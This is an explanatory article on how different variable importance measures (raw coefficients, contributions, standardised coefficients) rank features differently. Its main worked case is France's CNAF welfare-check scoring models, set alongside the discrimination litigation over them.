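# Variable importance measures for explaining the failures of deployed models

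## What does it mean to rank the features behind a harmful output?

Variable importance measures are numbers that rank the inputs of a statistical model by how much each one matters. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, traces the first of them to work that Wright published in 1921, and fields from ecology to market research now use them. When a deployed model, meaning one that an organisation runs on real cases, produces a harmful output, it injures someone, for example by wrongly flagging them for fraud. Investigators then want to know which inputs drove that output, and an importance measure gives them a ranked list. However, several measures are in common use, and they can rank the same inputs differently for the same person even when all the calculations are correct.

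### A model with two features

Take an invented welfare office that wants to decide which claimants to audit for overpayments. Its model has two features (a feature is one input of the model): the number of months a claimant has drawn the benefit, and the number of income declarations the claimant filed late in the past year. The model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds a constant, the intercept:

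score = −4 + 0.03 × months + 0.5 × late declarations

A sum of this kind is a linear score. One claimant has drawn the benefit for 60 months and filed two declarations late, so her score is −4 + 1.8 + 1.0 = −1.2.

Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, treats this score as log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, whereas log-odds can take any value, which is why the method can simply add up contributions on that scale and convert the total at the end:

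probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The claimant's odds of an overpayment are e^(−1.2), or 0.30, which is a probability of 23%. The developers chose the intercept and coefficients so that the model's probabilities fitted the results of past audits as closely as possible.

The exponential of a coefficient is an odds ratio, and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. Here each further late declaration multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or 1.65, and each further month multiplies them by 1.03. These multipliers are the same for everybody, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability. A third late declaration would take this claimant from 23% to 33%, while a first one would take a newcomer with zero months and a clean record from 1.8% to 2.9%. Contributions add up only on the log-odds scale, so all the contributions below are in log-odds.

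The office uses a decision threshold to choose which claimants to audit based on their predicted probabilities. Suppose it audits everyone at or above 20%, which corresponds to a score of about −1.39. The claimant's score of −1.2 is above the threshold, so the office flags her, stops her payments while an inspector goes through her bank statements, and finds nothing. The flag is a harmful output, but the model may not have malfunctioned. If its probabilities are accurate, about 77 of every 100 claimants with her score owe nothing.

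So which feature was behind the flag, her five years on the benefit or her two late declarations?

### The measures

The simplest candidate is the raw coefficient, β, which is the change in the score when a feature rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Late declarations have a coefficient of 0.5 and months have 0.03, so late declarations rank first. The raw coefficient describes only the model, so anyone who has the formula can read it off without looking at data on claimants.

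A feature's coefficient times its value, β·x, is what the feature adds to one case's score, compared with a feature value of zero. For this claimant, months add 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 and late declarations add 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so months rank first. These terms and the intercept sum exactly to her score.

The third measure, the standardised coefficient, depends on the population being scored. It is β·SD, the change in the score when a feature rises by one standard deviation (SD, the typical distance from the average). Suppose the office's claimants have drawn the benefit for 40 months on average, with an SD of 30 months, and average 0.4 late declarations, with an SD of 0.8. The standardised coefficient is then 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 for months and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for late declarations. Months come first again, but this time because claimants differ a great deal in how long they have drawn the benefit. If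 another office used the same formula on claimants who had all joined in the same year, the standardised coefficient of months would be far smaller.

Many textbooks also divide β·SD by the standard deviation of the outcome. That divisor is the same for every feature in a model, so it doesn't change the ranking. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, gives two equivalent ways to get the textbook version in linear regression: standardise every variable before fitting the model, or fit it on the original variables and rescale the coefficients afterwards.

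The standardised coefficient also has a per-case form, the standardised contribution (β·SD)·z, where the z-score z is the number of standard deviations a case lies above or below the population mean. The claimant's 60 months give z = (60 − 40)/30 = 0.67, and her two late declarations give z = (2 − 0.4)/0.8 = 2. Her standardised contributions are 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.6 for months and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for late declarations, so late declarations rank first again.

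The standard deviation cancels out of this last product, leaving the coefficient times the distance from the mean (subtracting the mean is known as centring). The two contributions add up to 1.4, which is the gap between the claimant's score of −1.2 and the −2.6 of a claimant with average values on both features. The root mean square of a feature's contributions across all claimants equals the absolute value of its standardised coefficient, β·SD.

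| Measure | Formula | Describes | Months | Late declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | β | the model | 0.03 | **0.5** |
| Coefficient times value | β·x | one case, counted from zero | **1.8** | 1.0 |
| Standardised coefficient | β·SD | the model in a population | **0.9** | 0.4 |
| Standardised contribution | (β·SD)·z | one case, counted from the population mean | 0.6 | **0.8** |

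### Achen's three kinds of importance

Social scientists faced this problem long before anyone used a scoring model on welfare claimants. The political scientist Christopher Achen devoted a chapter of his 1982 book *Interpreting and Using Regression* to variable importance and distinguished three meanings of the term. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015), a statistician's review of the field, describes them.

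Theoretical importance, which other authors call causal importance, is how much a change in the variable affects the outcome. Achen measured it with the raw coefficient, provided the variable has a natural scale. Level importance is the variable's average influence on the level of the outcome, which he measured by multiplying the coefficient by the variable's mean. Dispersion importance concerns the spread of the outcome. Achen measured it with the standardised coefficient, but complained that researchers reported this number everywhere even though they seldom wanted to know about dispersion.

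Achen's categories closely match the measures above, except that level importance uses the population's mean where coefficient times value uses one person's value. In the invented office, the level importance of months is 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 and that of late declarations is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. These figures describe the average claimant, and with the intercept they add up to the average score of −2.6. To explain why one person was wrongly flagged, an investigator does the same multiplication with that person's own 60 months and two late declarations. A smaller difference is that Achen wrote about linear regression, where the sum is the prediction. In logistic regression the sum is the log-odds, so his categories apply directly to the log-odds and only indirectly to the probability.

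### Statisticians have not settled on one meaning

The argument continued after Achen proposed his scheme. Grömping lists seven simple metrics that an analyst can take from ordinary regression output, among them raw coefficients, correlations with the outcome, standardised coefficients and the gain in fit when a variable enters the model last. She then covers more elaborate metrics, including several that different authors had invented more than once. She predicts that there will "never be an agreed unique allocation of importances" when variables are correlated, and doubts that the field will even accept a single definition of importance.

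Her own worked example is less extreme than that forecast. She applied the metrics to data on 182 Swiss provinces, with a fertility index as the outcome and five explanatory variables. One metric depends on the order in which the variables enter the model, and she set it aside as unreasonable. All the others ranked education first, and most ranked the results of an army examination second, though the shares they gave it varied enormously. Different metrics can therefore agree on the most important variable, and an analyst whose data happen to produce that agreement may never notice that the metrics measure different things.

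Researchers disagree about whether a variable with a coefficient of zero should always get an importance of zero. Feldman, who designed one of the elaborate metrics, required it. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, used two causal diagrams to argue against this requirement. In one, a variable affects the outcome only through two other variables in the model. Its coefficient is zero because those two already carry its effect, but anyone planning to intervene would call it important. In the other, the variable is a by-product with no effect on the outcome, so zero is the right answer. The same regression equation fits both diagrams, so the analyst cannot tell from the coefficients which one is true.

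This objection is good when the question is what causes overpayments, but much weaker when the question is what produced a score. The office's formula is known exactly, and a feature with a coefficient of zero added nothing to anyone's score, even if it affects people's finances. *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models* makes the same distinction, noting that its comparisons summarise the structure of a predictive model and do not necessarily estimate causal effects. Investigators of a deployed model can therefore set aside part of the statisticians' dispute, but not all of it, because the measures in the table disagree even about a formula that is fully known.

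Recent practice is no more uniform. For logistic regression, *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning in surgery, takes feature importance directly from the coefficients or the odds ratios. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) names the standardised coefficients instead. Much of the work on explaining single predictions starts from the gradient of the model multiplied by the input. The gradient of a linear model is its list of coefficients, so this product is coefficient times value. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that several popular requirements for an explanation lead to this product, or something near it, when the model is close to linear. They also report that the field has no consensus on what a correct explanation is.

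In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) call importance "inherently subjective" and conclude that the analyst should define the quantity that fits the purpose before choosing how to estimate it. They focus on predictive power, but the same order applies when the purpose is to explain a harmful output.

### Three questions that investigators run together

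We can't say which variable matters more until we specify the choice being made. King illustrates this with a made-up regression in which each apple a person eats per week goes with 1.5 fewer doctor visits a year, and each orange with 0.25 fewer. Someone who can have one more piece of fruit would do better with the apple. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange costs 5, a dollar buys either two apples, for three fewer visits, or twenty oranges, for five fewer. The ranking reverses even though the coefficients are the same.

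"Which feature drove the flag?" is underspecified in the same way, and at least three questions hide in it.

The raw coefficients in the formula show what the model responds to. Developers use them when they want to know what a given change in the inputs would do. One fewer late declaration would have lowered the claimant's score to −1.7, below the threshold. One fewer month would have lowered it only to −1.23, still above the threshold, and she would have needed seven fewer months to avoid the flag.

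The claimant and her lawyer want to know what raised her score. The answer is a list of how much each feature contributed in her case, and it depends on the baseline, which is the case or population she is compared with. If the baseline is zero months on the benefit and zero late declarations, her time on the benefit raised her score more than her late declarations did (1.8 against 1.0). If the baseline is the average claimant, her late declarations raised it more (0.8 against 0.6).

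An auditor of the whole system wants to know what makes scores differ across people, and so whom the office tends to single out. The standardised coefficient is the natural measure to use. If the two features are uncorrelated, the variance of the scores is the sum of the squared standardised coefficients, 0.81 + 0.16 = 0.97, and months on the benefit account for about 84% of it. The office's model therefore sorts people mostly by how long they have drawn the benefit, although this claimant stands out from the rest more for her late declarations.

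An investigation can easily confuse the size of a feature's coefficient with how much that feature contributed to one person's score. A French welfare model with public coefficients has far more than two features, and a reader given a long list of coefficients will naturally look for the largest. If the inquiry then reports that late declarations "drove" the claimant's flag because 0.5 is larger than 0.03, it has described the formula rather than her case. Her standardised contributions happen to give the same order as the coefficients. For a claimant with 100 months and one late declaration, the same coefficients would give the opposite order, with months contributing 1.8 and the late declaration 0.3.

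## Do the measures disagree on a real deployed model?

The measures disagree on DMDE 2018, a logistic regression that France's family-benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), used to select households for checks from late 2019 until January 2026. Recent litigation has the largest odds ratio in the model but accounts for little of the variation in scores, because fewer than one household in a hundred has a case. For a hypothetical lone parent on minimum income, the feature that contributes most to the score is either her minimum income or her lack of earnings, depending on the household used as the baseline.

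### How CNAF used the scores

CNAF's network of local offices pays benefits to 13.8 million households every month. Many of the amounts depend on what people declare about their income, work, home and family, so mistakes in the declarations lead to overpayments that the offices later reclaim. DMDE stands for *datamining données entrantes*, or data mining of incoming data. DMDE 2018 predicted whether a household's file contained an overpayment of at least €600 running over at least six months, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a technical note on the model's successor.

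CNAF built the model on files from its annual survey, in which inspectors check randomly selected households. Random selection matters because a model trained only on households that someone already suspected would tend to reproduce those suspicions.

The model scored every household each month. Inspectors worked from a list sorted from highest to lowest score, though they could also consider other information and the practicalities of planning visits. In 2024 the scores led to 166,000 checks. A third of these took place on site, often at people's homes, and the rest were requests for documents.

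### Who was harmed, according to critics

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association, began asking about the system in 2022. Its lawyer Bastien Le Querrec recounts the effort in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*. CNAF refused to hand over the source code, arguing that publishing it would undermine the fight against fraud. In December 2022 the commission on access to administrative documents advised that CNAF could withhold the version in use but not the old ones. The association received two old versions in 2023, with some criteria blacked out, and ran simulated households through them. It found that scores rose as signs of poverty accumulated, and published the results that November.

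Fifteen organisations took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined them in January 2026. The coalition's statement, *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (European Network Against Racism, ENAR, 2026), lists low income, unemployment, the minimum income benefit and disability benefits among the factors that raise a score. Critics say the harm begins with the check itself. Génération-NT's news article *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* mentions home visits, demands for personal documents, questions to neighbours and suspended benefits. It also quotes an unpublished opinion by the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, that the tool appeared to over-check the poorest and that there seemed to be a presumption of indirect discrimination.

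The disability item on the coalition's list fits DMDE 2018 badly. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018*, an undated table of the model's odds ratios, divides recipients of the disability allowance (AAH) into four groups. The largest, 9.3% of all files, has an odds ratio of 0.5, so the allowance lowered these households' scores, other things being equal. Two small groups have odds ratios above 1 but together make up only 1.2% of files. Le Querrec's account of disability targeting concerns earlier versions of the model, and the critics had little chance to notice the change. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court brief of 30 January 2026, complains that the claimants still had not seen the 2018 odds ratios.

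CNAF rejects the charge of discrimination. It says that the checks look for errors in declarations rather than fraud, and that a person decides whether to open a check. It says the model leans towards people on low incomes because the benefits most prone to overpayment are means-tested, so a model that predicts overpayments can't avoid taking people's economic situation into account. It adds that DMDE targets households with no resources less than those with small and irregular resources, and that random selection would lead to more checks on households with none.

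The agency also stresses that the model accounts for fewer than 1% of its checks. That figure is correct but rather flattering, because 92% of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic corrections based on data exchanged with other bodies. In CNAF's press kit *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), a CNAF official puts the model's share of checks made by staff at 6.5%. Its share of on-site checks, the most intrusive kind, was 46%.

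### Litigation, nationality and earnings

The model treats each of the 41 features in CNAF's table as a set of categories. Each feature has a reference category, whose coefficient is fixed at zero and whose odds ratio is therefore 1. For family situation, the reference category is couples with children. Lone parents have an odds ratio of 1.7 relative to these couples, so their raw coefficient is ln 1.7 = 0.53.

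The table also gives the share of the sample in each category, so we can calculate how much each feature makes scores vary. For a yes-or-no feature with coefficient β that is present in a share p of files, the standard deviation of its contribution to the score is β × √(p(1 − p)). A litigation case in the past 12 months has an odds ratio of 3.3, so β = ln 3.3 = 1.19. It is present in 0.8% of files, so the standard deviation is 1.19 × √(0.008 × 0.992) = 0.11.

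A feature with several categories has several coefficients, so each one has to be weighted by its share of files. Household earnings have six categories:

| Earnings, in multiples of the minimum wage | Odds ratio | Coefficient | Share of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference category) | 1 | 0 | 31.7% |
| Less than 6 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 19.0% |
| 6 to 15 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 20.8% |
| 15 to 26 | 0.7 | −0.36 | 13.4% |
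| More than 26 | 0.3 | −1.20 | 13.0% |
| Unknown | 1.5 | 0.41 | 2.1% |

CNAF doesn't state the period, but the bands make sense as annual earnings divided by the monthly minimum wage. The weighted mean of the coefficients is −0.11, and their standard deviation around that mean is 0.47. This standard deviation serves the same purpose as the standardised coefficient of a numerical feature.

The next table compares six features. The odds ratios and shares come from CNAF, and I calculated the coefficients and standard deviations from the rounded odds ratios. Each row shows the category whose coefficient is farthest from zero, except in the last column, which covers all of the feature's categories.

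| Feature | Category shown | Odds ratio | Raw coefficient | Share of files | Standard deviation of the feature's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household earnings | More than 26 times the minimum wage | 0.3 | −1.20 | 13.0% | **0.47** |
| Recent litigation | Yes | **3.3** | 1.19 | 0.8% | 0.11 |
| Family situation | Couple, partner absent from the home | 2.3 | 0.83 | 0.4% | 0.20 |
| Disability allowance | In payment, quarterly income assessment | 0.5 | −0.69 | 9.3% | 0.20 |
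| Months on minimum income (RSA), past 18 | 13 or more | 1.8 | 0.59 | 16.8% | 0.23 |
| Nationality of the claimant | Outside the EU | 1.6 | 0.47 | 7.6% | 0.12 |

Litigation and the best-paid households have equally strong associations with the outcome, in opposite directions. Their log-odds coefficients are 1.19 and −1.20, which are equal given the rounding. Litigation stands out more in the table because its odds ratio of 3.3 is the highest, while the ratio for the best-paid households is 0.3. Multiplying the odds by 0.3 is the same as dividing them by 3.3, but large reductions look small as odds ratios because they must fall between 0 and 1.

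The order of litigation and nationality depends on the measure. A litigation case raised a household's score two and a half times as much as having a claimant from outside the EU did. But if the sample shares held for all 13.8 million households, litigation would have affected about 110,000 of them and non-EU nationality more than a million. The standard deviations are 0.11 for litigation and 0.12 for nationality. Litigation therefore belongs near the top of an explanation of how the model scored a particular household with a court case, but slightly below nationality in an explanation of which groups the scores separated, where both rank far below earnings.

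Across all 41 features, the contribution of earnings has the largest standard deviation, twice that of the next two, which are months on RSA and a feature that tracks changes in quarterly income. Litigation is in the lower half. Earnings are so far ahead mainly because of the reduction for the best-paid 13% of households. If the coefficient for their band were zero, the standard deviation of the earnings contribution would fall from 0.47 to 0.21, about the same as for family situation. Households with low earnings have odds ratios only a little above that of the reference category, households with no earnings. The critics say that the model targets the poor, and in the earnings coefficients, at least, it did so mostly by lowering the scores of the well paid.

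### A lone parent's file

In an invented household, the claimant is a French lone parent who has no earnings and has received RSA for at least 13 of the past 18 months. She has no litigation case and no right to the disability allowance. The calculation omits the other 35 features.

Coefficient times value is simple to compute for categories, because the value is 1 for the category that applies and 0 for all the others. RSA contributes 0.59 and family situation 0.53. Her lack of earnings contributes exactly 0 on this measure, because having no earnings is the reference category.

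Her earnings contribute zero because of the choice of baseline. The reference categories compare her with a couple with children who have neither earnings nor RSA, which is an unusual household. Her lawyer might instead ask why she is more likely to face a check than a couple with children who have top-band earnings and no RSA. With the same model and the same file, earnings then contribute 0 − (−1.20) = 1.20 and rank first, while RSA stays at 0.59 and family situation at 0.53.

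The sample average is a third possible baseline. The centred (or standardised) contribution of a category is its coefficient minus the feature's average contribution across all files. For example, RSA's average contribution is 0.14, so her centred contribution is 0.59 − 0.14 = 0.45.

| Feature | From the reference categories | From the sample average | From the high-earning couple |
|---|---|---|---|
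| Months on RSA | **0.59** | **0.45** | 0.59 |
| Family situation | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Household earnings | 0 | 0.11 | **1.20** |
| Disability allowance | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Nationality | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Recent litigation | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |

I also calculated these figures from rounded odds ratios. The small entries in the middle column are correct, though they look odd. Being French lowered her score slightly compared with the average file, because the average includes some foreign claimants whose scores the model raised.

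The choice of baseline affects the size of the gap as well as the ranking. The model estimates her odds of a large overpayment at 1.7 × 1.8 = 3.1 times those of the household made up of reference categories, and 1.7 × 1.8 / 0.3 = 10.2 times those of the high-earning couple.

A feature's importance across a population may be a poor guide to its effect on a single case. Litigation is the least important of the six features by standard deviation, but if this claimant had been in a dispute during the past year, it would have added 1.19 to her score, twice as much as her RSA.

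### How precise are these numbers?

CNAF rounds its odds ratios to one decimal place, which matters most for the small ones. A printed 0.3 could be anything from 0.25 to 0.35, so the coefficient of the top earnings band lies between −1.39 and −1.05. From that alone, the standard deviation of earnings could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.53. Earnings rank first throughout that range, both in the population and in the comparison with the high-earning couple. Months on RSA and family situation, at 0.23 and 0.20, are close enough that the unrounded figures might reverse their order. For the lone parent, RSA can't rank below family situation, since a number that rounds to 1.8 is never smaller than one that rounds to 1.7.

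Sampling error is harder to judge because the table has no standard errors. CNAF's random survey now covers 6,000 files a year. If the 2016 and 2017 surveys were of similar size, the litigation coefficient would be based on about 100 files, and the true ratio could easily be noticeably different from 3.3. This uncertainty affects any claim that people with litigation cases are more likely to have been overpaid, but not the explanation of a score.

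The age of the data matters more for some measures than for others. CNAF says the data behind the model come from between October 2015 and March 2017, before reforms of the in-work benefit (*prime d'activité*) in 2019 and of housing benefit in 2021. The agency doesn't update its models between versions, so the raw coefficients apply equally to scores from 2019 and 2024. But the standard deviations and sample averages describe the population of 2016–2017, which may have changed since.

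Among households that had received a birth grant, the table also gives the share with a large overpayment as 788%, an evident misprint. None of the calculations above use that column. CNAF's reading note wrongly says that an odds ratio of 1.6 means the probability of a large overpayment is 1.6 times higher. The ratio applies to the odds, so a household that starts from a probability of 40% would go to 52%, only 1.3 times as much. The table gives no intercept, so nobody can use it to work out the lone parent's actual probability.

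### The 2026 replacement

In January 2026 CNAF replaced DMDE 2018 with a system of two logistic regressions, which have 17 and 11 features. It needed two because the government had begun to pre-fill the quarterly income declarations for RSA and the in-work benefit, which should prevent many errors. The first model covers the months before the change and the second the months after it. Another edition of the technical note, CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026*, gives the formula for combining them:

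score = (P1 × model 1 + P2 × model 2) / min(24, months on file)

P1 and P2 are the numbers of months in each period. For most households scored at the start of January 2026, the first model would have had a weight of 14/24 and the second 10/24. The first model's weight falls to zero in March 2027.

CNAF removed nationality, gender and address before selecting features. It also removed past checks, past litigation and nearly all data on how people interact with their local office. So two of the six features compared above are gone, and a third, the disability allowance, was dropped in the statistical selection. CNAF trained the models on 12,000 randomly checked files from October 2021 to March 2023, 18% of which had a large overpayment. It published the source code and the coefficients on 15 January 2026.

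The measures still disagree. In the second model, two categories share the highest odds ratio, 2.9, and each covers 5% of files. One is for people who receive more than €1,400 a month in benefits. The other is for people who repeatedly corrected the pre-filled income downwards, by more than €150 a month on average, without an official verifying the corrections. The benefits feature also has a middle category, €200 to €1,400, with an odds ratio of 1.8 and 58% of files. Its contribution therefore varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.32 against 0.23 for the corrections (own arithmetic, again from rounded ratios).

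In the first model, the feature for maintenance payments in the quarterly declarations has a misleading label. Its odds ratio is 1.9 whether the household declares that it receives maintenance or that it does not, and 1 only for households to which the question doesn't apply (45% of the sample). The feature seems to work mainly as a marker for filing quarterly declarations, which RSA and the in-work benefit require. It varies scores as much as any feature in that model, with a standard deviation of 0.32. An investigator who reported that maintenance payments drove a household's score would be giving the wrong explanation, even if the calculation was correct.

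### What critics object to in the new model

The claimants argue that the new models still discriminate directly. Using the published coefficients, La Quadrature du Net objects to every feature that raises the score and relates to family situation or economic vulnerability, including a partner without work (1.3 in both models), a child over 19 (1.5 and 2.1) and more than €250 a month of the in-work benefit (2.7 and 2.6). The brief's legal test is whether a protected criterion has an odds ratio above 1. CNAF answers that it needs the same criteria to calculate benefits. The claimants reply that using a criterion to calculate someone's benefits does not treat that person worse than others, but using it to select them for a check does.

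The claimants' test has a weakness as a way to interpret a model, because whether an odds ratio is above or below 1 depends on the reference category. CNAF uses zero income as the reference in both new models, and households with at least twice the minimum wage have ratios of 0.5 and 0.4. If CNAF had used those households as the reference, zero income would have ratios of 2 and 2.5, and the ranking of scores would be the same. In their brief, the claimants partly avoid this problem by also objecting to the low ratios for high incomes.

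The indirect discrimination argument relies on the scores themselves. The claimants cite an internal CNAF study from October 2025 that compares the households with the top 5% of scores with all households. According to the brief, lone parents, recipients of RSA and the in-work benefit, and claimants from outside the EU are over-represented in the new model's top group, even though nationality is no longer a feature. The claimants quote CNAF's defence, which disputes that the study is reliable or significant. They point out that CNAF's own statistics department carried out the study on every household in the system in 2024. If so, sampling error is not a concern, but over-representation alone doesn't settle the legal question of whether the difference in treatment has a legitimate justification.

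Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that La Quadrature du Net also objects that CNAF has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check how the coefficients came about. The code and a household's own file are enough to explain its score, but checking whether the coefficients reflect real differences in overpayment requires the training data.

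### The case before the Conseil d'État

The case, number 498440, began as a challenge to CNAF's refusal to withdraw the earlier system. CNAF's director never answered the claimants' request, and under French law that silence counted as a refusal from 16 September 2024. La Quadrature du Net and the other claimants filed their application on 15 October 2024. Since the replacement came into use, they have also asked the court, as a fallback, to strike down the refusal from January 2026 onwards because of the new models.

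The other half of the case concerns data-protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. CNAF says the decision is the inspector's choice to open a check, while the claimants say it is the score itself. They rely on a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision. They want the Conseil d'État to refer the question to that court, which could give an answer for the whole EU.

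The Conseil d'État told the parties that written submissions would close at the end of January 2026, and ENAR expected a public hearing in the spring. It is unclear whether the court has held that hearing or ruled.

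## What does a raw coefficient show, and when does it mislead?

In the case against CNAF, the claimants treat an odds ratio above 1 on a protected criterion as enough by itself to be evidence of discrimination. The raw coefficient is the right measure for that kind of argument because it is part of the model's rule, and nobody can make it smaller by choosing a different population.

Raw coefficients also expose features that a model should not use. Suppose the office's model added 0.9 to the score of every claimant with refugee status, which one claimant in 1,000 has. The standardised coefficient would be 0.9 × √(0.001 × 0.999) = 0.03, far below the 0.9 for months and the 0.4 for late declarations, so an auditor who ranked features by standardised coefficient would put refugee status last. But the model would still multiply each refugee's odds by 2.5, and if the law forbids using refugee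 status, it does so however few refugees there are. The absence of a coefficient proves much less, as the claimants' complaint about nationality in CNAF's 2026 models illustrates.

Most of the trouble starts when people sort the coefficients by size and read the result as a ranking of importance.

### Units and ranges

Suppose the office adds monthly income to its model, and each extra euro lowers the score by 0.0004. Income then has the smallest coefficient in the formula by magnitude, well below the 0.03 for months on the benefit. If the developers record income in thousands of euros instead, its coefficient becomes −0.4, larger in magnitude than the one for months, yet every claimant's score stays the same. Odds ratios make the problem worse, because the odds ratio for one euro is 0.9996, which a table with two decimals would print as 1.00, the value that means no effect.

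Features can also differ in how far they vary. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives an invented model of exam scores in per cent:

score = 10 + 1.5 × hours of preparation + 5 × mood

Mood has the larger coefficient, but it ranges only from 0 to 5, so it can change the score by at most 25 points. Preparation ranges from 0 to 50 hours and can change the score by up to 75. A student still needs the raw coefficients to compare one more hour of preparation with a one-step improvement in mood.

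Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's range, as Honegger does here, removes the units but relies on the two most extreme cases. A single student who reported 200 hours would make preparation look four times as important. Larsson and Wallin (2025) also point out in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* that a sample's extremes often depend on its size.

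### Rare features

A yes-or-no feature always has a range of 1, so comparing ranges doesn't show whether a feature is rare. Suppose the office adds 1.5 to the score of anyone who has ever repaid a fraud penalty. This is now the largest coefficient in the formula, three times that of a late declaration, but it affects only one claimant in 200. CNAF's litigation variable was a real example.

Rare features also tend to have imprecise coefficients. In a linear regression with uncorrelated features, the standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of a yes-or-no feature's coefficient is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of cases that have the feature. It is therefore about seven times as large for a feature present in 0.5% of cases as for one present in half of them. In a long list of coefficients, some of the rare features near the top are probably there by chance.

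### The choice of reference category

Carnegie Mellon University's *Reference categories for discrete predictors*, a teaching note, fits a regression of children's test scores on whether and when their mothers worked during the child's first three years. The note refits the model with different reference categories:

| Mother's work | Average score | Reference: did not work | Reference: years 2 or 3 | Reference: full time in year 1 |
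|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not work | 82.0 | 0 | −3.9 | −5.2 |
| Started in year 2 or 3 | 85.9 | 3.9 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Part time in year 1 | 93.5 | **11.5** | **7.6** | **6.3** |
| Full time in year 1 | 87.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 0 |

The coefficient of part-time work is 11.5, 7.6 or 6.3 in the three versions, although the predictions and the differences between categories are identical. Part-time work is always 6.3 points above full-time work, and the gap between the highest and lowest categories is always 11.5 points. An investigator can therefore avoid the problem by reporting the gap between two named categories.

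This only works if readers know what the reference category is. Johfre and Freese (2021), in *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, examined tables in two leading social science journals and found that only half of those with a race variable, and a fifth of those with a gender variable, stated the reference category. They recommend choosing the reference deliberately, and they suggest using the lowest category when the categories order a quantity. CNAF's choice of "no earnings" follows this advice, but it made a lone parent's lack of earnings appear to contribute nothing to her score, so a reference that is sensible for a table can still be the wrong baseline for a particular person.

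Another option is to compare each category with an average. *Dummy variables and their interactions in regression analysis* (2015) describes two versions. Effect coding uses the unweighted mean of the categories, and weighted effect coding uses the sample mean, so larger categories count for more.

### From log-odds to probability

Because a coefficient's effect on the probability depends on the starting probability, one more late declaration can have very different effects:

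| Probability before | Probability after | Rise in percentage points | Ratio of probabilities | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.080 | 3.0 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.622 | **12.2** | 1.24 | 1.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.969 | 1.9 | 1.02 | 1.65 |

For a small change in a variable, the effect on the probability p is roughly the coefficient times p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) puts the limit at about 10%. Large overpayments are more common than that, at 18% in CNAF's recent data.

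Researchers often confuse the odds ratio with the risk ratio, as CNAF did in its reading note. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, cite a review that found this mistake in 26% of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology. In one trial that Knol and colleagues discuss, 11 of 14 doctors made a dosing error with one kind of drug label and 3 of 14 with another. The odds ratio is 13.4, but the first group was 3.7 times as likely to make an error.

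Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care* recounts the best-known case. A team led by Kevin Schulman showed doctors videotapes of actors describing chest pain and recorded which ones the doctors referred for a heart examination. The team reported an odds ratio of 0.6 for black patients compared with white patients, and the press concluded that black patients were 40% less likely to be referred. They were actually 7% less likely. The odds ratio exaggerated the difference because doctors referred nearly everyone. The journal's editors later wrote that they should not have allowed odds ratios in the abstract.

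### Interactions

The same study shows how a coefficient can mislead when the effect of one feature depends on another. The odds ratio for women compared with men was also 0.6, which suggested that doctors referred both black people and women less often. When three researchers at Dartmouth split the data by race and sex, they found that doctors had referred 90.6% of white men, of white women and of black men, but 78.8% of black women. Most of that gap came from one older actress, so the study is weak evidence even that doctors refer black women less often.

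A model can represent such a pattern with an interaction term, which multiplies two features. The log-odds of referral were 0.95 lower for black women than for everyone else. With white men as the reference group, the coefficients for race and sex are both 0, and the interaction term for black women is −0.95. With black women as the reference group, the coefficients for being white and being male are both 0.95, and the interaction term is −0.95. The two versions give identical predictions, but a reader who looked only at the race coefficient would conclude that race made no difference in the first and a large difference in the second.

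*Facilitating heterogeneous effect estimation via statistically efficient categorical modifiers* (2024) explains that a feature's own coefficient in a model with interaction terms describes its effect only in the reference group. Numerical features have the same problem. If the welfare office's score included the term 0.01 × months × late declarations, a late declaration would add 0.5 for a newcomer and 1.1 for someone with 60 months on the benefit. The formula would list 0.5 as the coefficient for late declarations, or 0.9 if the developers measured months from the average of 40. An investigator therefore has to calculate the effect for the person in question.

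### Size and statistical significance

A coefficient's size and its statistical significance are different things. A significance test divides the coefficient by its standard error to check whether the data are compatible with a true value of zero. A large coefficient can turn out not to be significant, and a tiny one can be significant if there are enough data.

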